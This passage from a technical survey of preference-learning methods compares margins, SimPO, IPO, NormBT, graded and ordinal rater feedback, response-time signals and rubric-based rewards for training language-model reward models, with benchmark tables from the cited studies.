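Target margins raised or lowered the score by about a point at most. The scaled loss did better than the margin in all four direct comparisons and beat the plain loss in three. Its gains were clearest with the carefully filtered ratings, though that study also used a far larger model. Xie and colleagues suggest that margins hurt their models by making them overfit to noisy ratings.

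The results on close pairs were less favourable. RewardBench's "Chat-Hard" category contains pairs of a good answer and a great one. In three of the four comparisons, the target margin lowered the score in this category by 1.8 to 2.9 points. In Llama 2, the larger margins also slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs.

Developers have to guess the numbers used in the margin and the scaled loss. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that neither method comes with a model of how people assign grades. Without one, a developer has no principled way to decide whether "significantly better" should get two or three times the weight of "slightly better", and has to tune the numbers again whenever the grading scale changes. In Llama 2, at least, margins that differed by a factor of three gave almost the same average accuracy.

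Their alternative learns the boundaries between grades from the data. Suppose the model learns that "slightly better" covers predicted gaps from about 0.5 to 2. It would then give that grade a probability of 36 percent at a gap of 1.2, but only 9 percent at a gap of 4. The loss therefore rises when the gap is too large for the grade, which never happens with a target margin. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their models came within one grade of the annotators' choice on about 85 percent of new pairs. This is more direct evidence that a model has learned the size of a difference than the figures in the table above, which measure only whether the better answer scored higher.

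### The same margin for every pair

A fixed margin carries no information about any pair, and with unlimited labels it would widen the predicted gaps without changing their order. But wider gaps in a policy mean larger differences between the probabilities of its answers, so what the model writes can still depend on the margin. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, built one into a variant of DPO. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, multiplied by β, as its reward:

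loss = −log σ(β × difference in average log-probability − γ).

The margin γ is the same for every pair. With β at 2 and γ at 1, both within the recommended ranges, a pair meets the margin when the chosen answer's average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's. The chosen answer's tokens are then typically 1.6 times as probable as the rejected answer's.

Meng and colleagues tested how much the margin contributed on two versions of Mistral 7B. For the base version, they did the imitation training themselves and used the existing answers in UltraFeedback. For the chat version, they started from the released model and paired the best and worst of five answers it had generated.

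| | Base version, AlpacaEval 2 | Base version, Arena-Hard | Chat version, AlpacaEval 2 | Chat version, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SimPO with no margin | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |

The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. The margin accounts for most of the improvement over DPO in the base version. In the chat version, it adds only about a point or less, and most of the improvement came from the different definition of reward.

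As the margin grew, the model's accuracy in ranking new pairs kept improving, but its win rate on AlpacaEval rose and then fell. Large margins also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers, which resembles the likelihood displacement seen with DPO. Meng and colleagues warn that this drop can eventually make the model degenerate. Ranking accuracy is the usual measure of success for margins in reward models, so these results are a reason to check the policy's performance too.

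*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives SimPO's gradient and argues that the margin keeps training the model to favor the chosen answer even after the model ranks the pair correctly, whether or not that answer is factually grounded. If a rater chose a fluent answer that contained an error, the margin would make the model more confident in the error too. The plain loss also has this problem, but its effect fades sooner.

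### Margins from the model's own predictions

Ratings cost money, and a fixed margin ignores the differences between pairs. Some methods therefore calculate a separate margin for each pair from the model's own predicted gaps. Two of these methods use the predicted gap in opposite ways.

To widen the smallest predicted gaps, Qin and colleagues proposed a margin for pairs whose predicted gap is below the average of the current training batch. The margin equals that average, and other pairs keep the plain loss. If the average is 1.5, a pair with a predicted gap of 0.2 receives a push of 0.79 instead of 0.45, while a pair with a gap of 3 still receives 0.05.

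In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead raise the margin when the predicted gap is large and lower it when the gap is small. They treat a small gap as a sign that the label may be wrong or the answers nearly equal. A penalty keeps the margins close to a common value.

They added this rule to SimPO and trained four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average of three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard, rose for every model:

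| | SimPO | SimPO with varying margins |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.1% | 47.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.2% | 46.0% |

Protection from wrong labels doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Sun, Wu and colleagues reversed 20 percent of the labels, Mistral's average fell to 23.1 percent with SimPO and 24.7 percent with varying margins. That is a 1.6-point advantage for varying margins, down from 2.1 points on the original labels. If the method worked mainly by limiting the harm from wrong labels, its advantage should have grown.

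The shape of the loss helps to explain this. Lowering the margin from 1 to 0.5 reduces the push from 0.73 to 0.62 when the predicted gap is zero. But in the *Zulu Dawn* example, where the label was wrong and the predicted gap was −5.5, the push would stay above 99 percent of its maximum. Lowering the margin for doubtful labels therefore reduces their push when the predicted gap is near zero, but has almost no effect on wrong labels when the gap is far below zero.

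More fundamentally, a predicted gap is the model's current estimate, not a measurement of quality. A small gap may mean that the answers are equally good or that the model has missed an important difference. Sun, Wu and colleagues in effect assume the first, and Qin and colleagues the second. The predicted gap alone can't show which is true of a given pair.

### A target that training can reach

All the losses with a target margin still reward a wider gap after the model has met the target. IPO, the loss proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, has a target at which training can stop, so that preferences that look certain no longer overwhelm the restraint toward the reference model. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

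loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²,

where *h* is the difference between the log-ratios of the two answers, which is DPO's predicted gap divided by β. The constant τ sets the strength of the restraint, as β does in DPO. With τ at 0.1, the target for *h* is 5. The policy can multiply the reference model's odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148, and any further widening makes the loss rise again.

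If a pair has many labels and the better answer wins a share *p* of them, the average squared loss is lowest at h = (2p − 1)/(2τ), while the average DPO loss is lowest at h = log(p/(1 − p))/β.

| Chance that the better answer wins | DPO's target for *h*, β = 0.1 | IPO's target for *h*, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

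IPO limits how far the policy moves even when labels are unanimous, so a small sample that happens to be unanimous does limited damage. But it almost ignores differences among very clear pairs, because win rates of 99 and 100 percent have nearly the same target. Most datasets have only one label per pair, which gives every pair a target of 5 regardless of how much better the chosen answer is.

IPO has usually done worse than DPO on common benchmarks. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, who tuned each method separately, IPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.3 to 6.5 points lower in all four settings. IPO beat DPO on Arena-Hard in one setting, with 17.8 percent to DPO's 15.9. These benchmarks measure the quality of answers, and don't directly measure how well a method limits drift, which is the purpose of IPO's finite target. A limit might still be useful where training would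 otherwise push a preference too far, as when Geng and colleagues' model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.

### Subtle pairs that receive weak updates

Changing the target or the weight changes how strongly the loss pushes on the predicted gap. But how much the model learns also depends on how far apart the network places the two answers, so it learns little from two programs that differ by one logical error.

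At the ICML conference in 2026, Xie and colleagues presented a correction called NormBT. It multiplies the loss for each pair by

average distance / distance between the two answers,

where the average is a running one over recent batches. Suppose the average distance is 10 and the model misranks two pairs by the same amount, so that each has a push of 0.73. If the answers are 20 apart in one pair and 2 apart in the other, the final layer's gradients have sizes of 14.6 and 1.46. NormBT halves the first loss and multiplies the second by five, which makes both gradients 7.3.

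This correction needs no ratings, and it helped more than they did. The scores are for RewardBench:

| Model and training data | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, plain loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
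| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

When Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds on a smaller dataset, the gain on reasoning was 5.2 ± 2.1 points. The additional correct rankings were concentrated among pairs whose answers the network represented similarly. NormBT also chose better answers from large sets of candidates, as judged by a stronger reward model. Adding rated margins to NormBT lowered Gemma's average from 73.6 to 72.3.

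The correction has drawbacks. It weakens the updates from pairs that are far apart, and the Llama model trained on the Skywork data lost 2.2 points on ordinary chat and 1.1 on safety. It also depends on the running average, because distances change a lot during training. Without that average, Gemma's overall score fell to 67.8, well below its score with the plain loss.

A short distance between two answers can also mean that they are almost the same. NormBT would strengthen the update from the two replies in the story-game example just as it does for the faulty program, although there is little to learn from the two replies. Xie and colleagues limited this problem by leaving out pairs whose answers had identical ratings. They still needed ratings to decide which subtle pairs were worth learning from, even though their loss does not use the size of the difference.

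## The case for asking raters how much better

Developers can estimate how much better one answer is from a reward model, a judge or the model's own predictions, but supporters of graded feedback would ask the rater. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that most work on preference data tries to improve the wrong kind of label. A binary label records the removal of a dangerous error and a small improvement in wording as one win each. The rater can usually see which matters more, and Whitfill and Slocum's labellers said that judging the size of the difference added only roughly 6 to 10 percent to the time per pair.

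### How a grade separates two clear pairs

Suppose a rater forms an impression of how much better answer A is than answer B. The impression equals the quality gap plus a random error drawn from the logistic distribution that produces the Bradley–Terry model. A binary question records only whether the impression is above or below zero.

A graded question divides the same line at more points. Suppose the rater calls the answers tied when the impression is within 0.5 of zero, A "slightly better" when it is between 0.5 and 4, and A "much better" when it is above 4. The chance of "much better" is then σ(gap − 4), and the chances of the other grades are calculated the same way. The table applies this rule to two pairs for which raters would give nearly the same answers to a binary question.

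| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gap | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| A wins on a binary question | 95% | 99.9% |
| A is much better | 26% | 95% |
| A is slightly better | 66% | 5% |
| Tied | 5% | 0.1% |
| B is better | 3% | less than 0.1% |

When raters give each pair five graded labels, the second pair gets more "much better" grades than the first pair in 99 percent of samples. With five binary labels, A gets more wins in the second pair in only 23 percent of samples, because A usually wins all five comparisons in both pairs.

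The top grade also saturates. A pair with a gap of 10.9 would get "much better" 99.9 percent of the time, so distinguishing it from the second pair is as hard as distinguishing the first two pairs with binary labels. With the extra grade, the same problem occurs at gaps four units larger. A developer could add a grade above "much better", but it would help only if raters applied it consistently.

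### Models for ties and grades

Statisticians studied graded comparisons long before language models existed. In 1952, Henry Scheffé had judges grade each comparison on a symmetric scale, such as −3 to +3, and used an analysis of variance to estimate the differences between items. His method treats the steps between grades as equal.

Later work extended the Bradley–Terry model, starting with ties. Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 uses the kind of threshold described above. If raters declare a tie whenever their impression is within η of zero, then for a quality gap *d*

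P(A preferred) = σ(d − η), P(B preferred) = σ(−d − η),

and ties take up the rest. Davidson's model of 1970 keeps the odds of A against B at e^d, as in the original model, and sets

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν),

where ν controls how common ties are. The two models can agree about equal answers and still differ greatly about clear pairs. Here both give equal answers a one-third chance of a tie:

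| Quality gap | Ties, Rao and Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 2.9 | 7% | 18% |
| 6.9 | 0.15% | 3.1% |

If raters behave as Davidson assumed, occasional ties still give some information about the size of a large gap. Under Rao and Kupper's model, ties become about as rare as upsets when the gap is large. A developer who infers large gaps from ties therefore needs to know which model fits the raters.

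Alan Agresti extended the approach to more than three grades in 1992, as Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) recount in *When Less Is More*. The reward models of Afsharrad and colleagues are of the same type and learn the boundaries between grades. Their experiments suggest that a model should learn these boundaries together with the rewards. They compared their method with three simpler losses that also use the grades in training, on 448 test pairs with seven possible grades. For the simpler losses, they fitted the boundaries only after training the reward model. One of the three, soft labels, replaces each grade with a fixed probability.

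| | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled loss, boundaries fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Soft labels, boundaries fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Target margin, boundaries fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Boundaries learned with the rewards | 29.7% | 72.5% |

The learned boundaries did best by a wide margin, but the model still missed the exact grade in 70 percent of pairs. It was within one grade in 72.5 percent of pairs, well below the 85 percent mentioned earlier, which comes from validation data.

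The benefit for ranking answers was less consistent. Across two benchmarks, two datasets and three base models, their main method beat the best of the three simpler losses in 7 of 12 comparisons. In one more detailed comparison, it made 282 ranking errors, while the plain loss made 433, and the average predicted gap on those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Part of the drop in the average gap may only reflect smaller predicted gaps overall.

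### Treating a grade as a share of the crowd

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) interprets grades differently. Each one stands for a number *Z* between 0 and 1, an estimate of the share of people who would prefer answer A. "Slightly better" could mean 75 percent. With *g* as the predicted gap in favour of A, the loss is

−Z log σ(g) − (1 − Z) log(1 − σ(g)),

and each label pushes *g* with strength Z − σ(g).

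The paper's central assumption, which it calls the wisdom of the crowd, is that the graded label *Z* averages out to the true share of people who prefer A. Graded and binary labels then update the model in the same direction on average, but the updates from graded labels vary less. If 75 percent of people prefer A, binary labels are either 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.19. If every rater instead answers "slightly better", *Z* is always 0.75 and the variance is zero. The paper proves that graded labels lower the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a model can fit random noise and is part of the bound on its error for new pairs.

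Under the same assumption, grades also distinguish the 95 percent pair from the 99.9 percent pair. Suppose raters use only "better", with a value of 1, and "slightly better", with a value of 0.75. *Z* averages 0.95 if 20 percent of them answer "slightly better", and 0.999 if only 0.4 percent do. Each share is four times the rate of upsets in binary labels, so it takes fewer ratings to detect the difference. The advantage is smaller than in the threshold example because "slightly better" here stands for a close pair.

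In the paper's experiments, finer scales produced better reward models, both on pairs like those in training and on pairs from other sources. Including a certain share of ties also helped. But an existing reward model supplied the labels, so they satisfied the assumption by design. People who mark an answer "slightly better" may not mean that 75 percent of the population would prefer it, which is a reason to define each grade that way in their instructions.

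Results with human grades are less encouraging. Afsharrad and colleagues tested soft labels that use the same loss, with probabilities chosen by hand. On RewardBench, these labels gave the best average of the three simpler losses in two of six comparisons and the worst, or joint worst, in the other four. Hand-chosen probabilities are guesses, and they can easily violate the assumption the theory depends on.

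### Certain verdicts that differ in importance

With enough binary labels, a developer could distinguish an answer that 95 percent of raters prefer from one that 99.9 percent prefer, but Whitfill and Slocum describe a case where more labels would not help. In one pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In another, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. In both pairs, nearly everyone chooses the better answer, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two pairs the same gap in score.

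They also prove that no training method can always find the preferred model from binary labels alone. For example, two developers might agree that one model answers a medical question better and another answers a question of style better, but one developer cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their binary labels are identical, so any method has to choose the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

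Training does involve such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the average loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives a model that explains the spelling example. Each prompt has its own noise level *q*, and raters prefer A with probability σ(gap / *q*). They prefer A 99.9 percent of the time if the gap is 0.7 and the noise level is 0.1, and equally often if the gap is 7 and the noise level is 1. Binary choices reveal only the ratio of gap to noise, however many a developer collects. A threshold model with one noise level for all pairs also fails here, because it predicts that nearly all raters will mark the spelling correction "much better", when they would probably all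 mark it "slightly better".

Grades with known margins can separate the gap from the noise, but a single pair per prompt is not enough. Most prompts in their data have only one pair, so Khorasani and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the noise from features of the prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their best method had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.4 percent for DPO and 15.3 percent for SimPO. That method also divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, so the improvement may not come entirely from the grades.

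Whitfill and Slocum propose a scale without a top grade. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such amounts. One labeller put 6.34 on replacing "#NAME?" with a proper list of data structures, but only 0.13 on choosing between two accurate explanations of the nuclear family. (These values are on the dataset's own scale.) Training then minimises

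(predicted gap − amount)².

In a small test, labellers judged answers to three prompts and also said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, and DPO in 83 percent. Whitfill and Slocum then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the full dataset:

| | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
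| The same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Both models were close to chance overall, so this is weak evidence that amounts produce a better model. But the change was in the expected direction, away from style and toward the pairs labellers valued most. Nobody paid money, and people may state amounts they would never spend.

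The impossibility proof shows that binary labels must sometimes fail, but not how often or how badly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) agrees that comparisons cannot identify exactly which answer benefits people most. It adds that a policy trained on comparisons may still provide nearly as much benefit, and describes work that measures how much is lost.

### Grading the answers instead of the difference

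*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model that reads one answer at a time and gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer, which is the model's predicted probability that the chosen answer wins. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2 on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best of the earlier models listed. The same base model scored 1.1 to 2.1 points lower when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

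This model still doesn't learn from binary labels how much better one answer is than another. If it assigns two answers ratings of 9 and 8 with certainty, it predicts a 100 percent chance that the first wins, the same as for ratings of 9 and 1. Training pushes the chosen answer's rating toward 9 and the rejected answer's toward 1, even when the rejected answer is nearly as good.

A second version therefore adds a label that marks each answer as good, normal or bad, and steers the answer's rating toward the matching third of the scale. To test this on role-play, the researchers collected 31,000 examples with careful manual labels and added an equal amount of general data without them. The average score was 66.3 with the plain loss, 67.9 with a target margin, 68.1 with the rating model and 70.2 with the extra labels. On general data, where a language model assigned the labels and people made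 only simple corrections, the 32-billion-parameter model's average fell slightly, from 74.2 to 73.9. The extra labels seem to help only when people assign them carefully.

### Raters who use the scale differently

The main objection to graded feedback is that raters apply the grades differently. In the threshold example, suppose a lenient rater says "much better" when the impression is above 2, and a strict one only when it is above 6. The lenient rater then gives that grade to the 95 percent pair 72 percent of the time, and the strict rater gives it to the 99.9 percent pair 71 percent of the time. A developer who doesn't know which rater gave the grade can't tell a clear pair from an extremely clear one.

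Older research on scores and comparisons raises the same concern about noise. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Comparisons were less noisy and usually faster, but each one typically provided less information. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that the better choice depends on how much noisier the scores are, not on the number of items or judgments. A graded comparison falls between the two formats, since the rater still judges one answer against another.

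Xu and colleagues argue that reducing grades to binary labels can improve a ranking. In their model, the quality gap determines how often each answer wins, but once a rater has picked a winner, the grade no longer depends on the gap and adds only noise. Suppose the better answer wins 73 percent of the time and winners get a score of 1 or 2 at random. A developer who averages these scores needs about 14 percent more comparisons than one who averages wins to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

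This assumption is probably too pessimistic for preference data. Llama 2's reward models ranked "significantly better" pairs correctly far more often than "negligibly better" ones, which would be surprising if the grades were unrelated to the gap between the answers. Xu and colleagues' theorem also concerns a simple counting rule. A method that detected that the grades were noise could ignore them, wasting only the raters' time.

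Raters often disagree even about which answer is better. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them picked the same report 71.4 percent of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of pairs. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with their own earlier choices only 68 percent of the time after three days. Agreement on the exact grade must be lower, because two raters can choose the same winner and grade it differently. Coarse grades can still be useful. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs marked "much better", where choices were more repeatable.

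Developers can correct for some differences in how labellers use the scale. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, so someone who names sums twice as large as everyone else's has no extra influence. However, this also removes a real difference if one labeller happened to receive pairs in which one answer was more clearly better.

Learned boundaries can adjust to an error that affects the whole dataset. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label by one grade, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random also did little harm. But their model has one set of boundaries for all raters. To correct for lenient and strict raters, it would need separate boundaries for each one, so developers would have to record who gave each label.

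*ResponseRank* avoids the problem by using only the order of grades within one rater's work, so it doesn't matter how freely a rater says "clearly better" or how much stronger one preference is than the next. The method sorts a rater's comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to reproduce that order in its predicted score gaps. It adds a fixed value of zero at the bottom of each list, which trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. If a list has only one comparison, the loss is the same as the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

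The researchers tried this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 crowdworkers labeled each pair and marked every preference as clear or slight. Using the stated strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over the plain loss, a difference that chance could explain. Using agreement among the four raters as the measure of strength raised accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the plain loss with about 30 percent fewer pairs.

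Averaging labels therefore recovered more than asking raters how much better one answer was, at least with a two-level grade. But averaging needs four labels per pair, which a developer could have used to cover four times as many pairs. Agreement also levels off as it nears 100 percent. If four raters judge independently, they all choose the better answer 81 percent of the time when the win rate is 95 percent, and 99.6 percent of the time when it is 99.9 percent.

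### Timing the choice

Response time could reveal the strength of a preference without an extra question. People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this pattern to estimate preference strength with a diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence moves randomly up and down but tends toward the better option, until it reaches one of two boundaries and the person chooses.

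In this model, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. For a quality gap *d*, the average decision time relative to a tie is

tanh(d/2) / (d/2).

| Chance that the better answer wins | Quality gap | Average decision time, relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.61 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.29 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 0.22 |

Decision time keeps falling after the choice is almost certain. A developer would need about 81 binary choices on each pair to separate the 95 and 99.9 percent pairs by two standard errors, but only about nine decision times. Li and colleagues divide the average choice, counted as +1 or −1, by the average decision time. This ratio is proportional to the gap, so it keeps growing with the gap after the win rate levels off.

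Under the model, a tie also takes 3.5 times as long to judge as a 99.9 percent pair, so a developer who pays raters by the hour gets fewer labels by selecting close pairs. Li and colleagues compared several methods under a fixed time budget, using three existing datasets of people's choices and response times. Methods that used decision times identified the best option more often than those that used choices alone, and a rule that favoured close pairs did worse than both. However, they fitted the diffusion model to each participant and then simulated new choices and times from it, so their estimate of how useful decision times are assumes that the model is right.

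Two later papers extend the idea to training language models. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) applies it to neural network reward models, with a loss designed so that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that has to adapt to a new group of people from a few examples of their choices. It proves that this is sometimes impossible with binary labels alone, and that adding response times makes it possible.

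All of this depends on measuring the time people spend deciding. Li and colleagues assume that the time a person needs to take in the options is constant, which is hard to believe for two long answers from a language model. They also warn that crowdworkers' attention may wander. In simulations where each group of comparisons had its own typical speed, *ResponseRank* matched the plain loss with 61 to 83 percent of the data. On MultiPref, the recorded times were not a useful measure of preference strength, even when the method compared times only within one rater's work. Those times also included the time crowdworkers spent grading their preferences, judging separate qualities and writing justifications.

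## The case for comparing strong answers closely with each other

Grades, margins and filters are ways to get more out of pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Other researchers would instead compare strong answers with each other. They argue that training moves a policy toward whichever answers its reward model scores highest, so the reward model has to rank the best answers correctly, while mistakes about the rest are tolerable. Touvron and colleagues held nearly the opposite view when they built Llama 2, that accuracy matters most on pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

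### Why mistakes at the top cost most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the formula behind DPO, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β). Suppose an answer's true reward is the share of the reference model's answers that it beats, so the best answer has a reward of 1 and the median answer 0.5. With β at 0.1, the best answer's multiplier is 148 times the median answer's. The top tenth of answers gets 63 percent of the probability, and the bottom tenth gets less than 0.01 percent.

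Now suppose the reward model puts some answers in the wrong order but keeps the same even spread of scores. Let t(u) be the true reward of the answer that gets a score of *u*. The trained policy's win rate against the reference model is then

∫₀¹ t(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the KL divergence from the reference model doesn't depend on *t*. A mistaken reward model moves the policy exactly as far as an accurate one, but toward different answers.

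The paper compares reward models that reverse the order of the best answers with ones that reverse the order of the worst. The win rates below follow from its formula. The last column is for a reward model that ranks the top tenth of answers correctly and reverses the order of the rest.

| β | KL divergence | All in order | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed | Only top tenth in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
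| 0.5 | 0.15 | 66% | 60% | 63% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 63% | 79% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 60% | 90% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 95% | 55% | 95% | 84% |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 99% | 51% | 99% | 99% |

Reversing the order of the top half of answers gives a median answer the highest score. The win rate rises at first, because the policy stops producing bad answers, and then falls toward 50 percent as the policy settles on that median answer. The policy's score rises throughout. Researchers call this pattern reward over-optimization, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it mainly to errors in ranking the best answers. Reversing the bottom half lowers the win rate by at most a few points.

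The last column supports their stronger claim, that ranking the top answers correctly is enough, but only for a policy that moves far from its starting point. At a divergence of 0.65, a reward model that ranks only the top tenth of answers correctly does worse than one that reverses the order of the whole top half, so a developer who trains lightly still needs a reward model that can rank ordinary answers.

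The theorem also measures reward by rank, which can exaggerate how much the differences between answers matter. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An answer at the 99th percentile then beats one at the 90th percentile 74 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it wins only 55 percent of the time, and confusing the two does little harm. Close comparisons between the best answers are therefore most valuable where those answers still differ considerably in true reward. The theorem also assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, whereas real reward models often give higher scores for features such as length.

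### Turning a close comparison into a criterion

A policy rarely produces excellent answers before training, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. Simply training on a judge's choices between such answers didn't work well. They trained ordinary reward models on GPT-4.1's verdicts about pairs of medical answers and used each one to train a policy. The policy won 26.8 percent of its test comparisons when the reward model was trained on pairs of the starting model's own answers, but only 22.4 percent when it was trained on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7 percent but didn't improve the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The team suspects that the reward model learned superficial features from the stronger answers, and notes that others have trained successfully on such answers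 with far more data.

They therefore used the strong answers to write a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all of them. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and writes an initial rubric.
2. A language model scores a pool of candidate answers with the rubric.
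3. GPT-4.1 reads the two highest-scoring answers, identifies what separates them, and adds or rewrites criteria to capture the difference.
4. The new rubric scores the pool again, and the process repeats with the new top two.

One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Both candidate answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 compared the answers and added a criterion for urgent imaging, which only the first recommended. With the refined rubric, the first answer scored 25 out of 27 and the second 22. One point of that three-point gap came from a criterion about other cranial nerves, but the first answer, as printed in the paper, doesn't mention those nerves. Either the paper shortened the answer or the grader made a mistake.

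Zhang and colleagues used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the last row, they drew candidates from 16 leading models.

| Training | General prompts, win rate | Health, win rate | HealthBench score | Finance, win rate |
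|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.9% | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% |
| Initial rubrics | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

With about 1,000 test prompts, the general and health win rates have a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so chance could explain some of the individual steps. The overall trend is the same in all three fields. In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

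GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The team used one model for both so that differences between two models' preferences wouldn't obscure the effect of the rubrics. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences, not whether people would share them. The rise in the HealthBench score is more independent evidence.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of closeness. Both answers in each pair, good or great, came from the same model, so the conditions differ in the quality of the answers but not in the intended gap between them. No condition paired a great answer with a poor one. The results show that strong answers are better material for a rubric than mediocre ones, perhaps partly because they contain more facts worth listing.

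Even the refined rubrics separated strong answers poorly. On pairs from Qwen3-8B, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's choice 40.3 percent of the time, and the best refined ones 49.2 percent. On pairs from the weaker base model, agreement rose from 66.2 to 69.8 percent. These figures count ties as errors, so a rubric can score below 50 percent without doing worse than guessing.

### A correct ranking can still teach slowly

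Reinforcement learning makes an answer more probable when it scores above the policy's average. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, training has little to work with, even if their order is perfect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn from the policy. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

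(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound on training time rises tenfold.

To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. An existing reward model supplied the "true" reward. They also made a compressed version of it that ranked all answers in the same order but with smaller differences between their scores.

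| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Correct rankings of the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from pairs of the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
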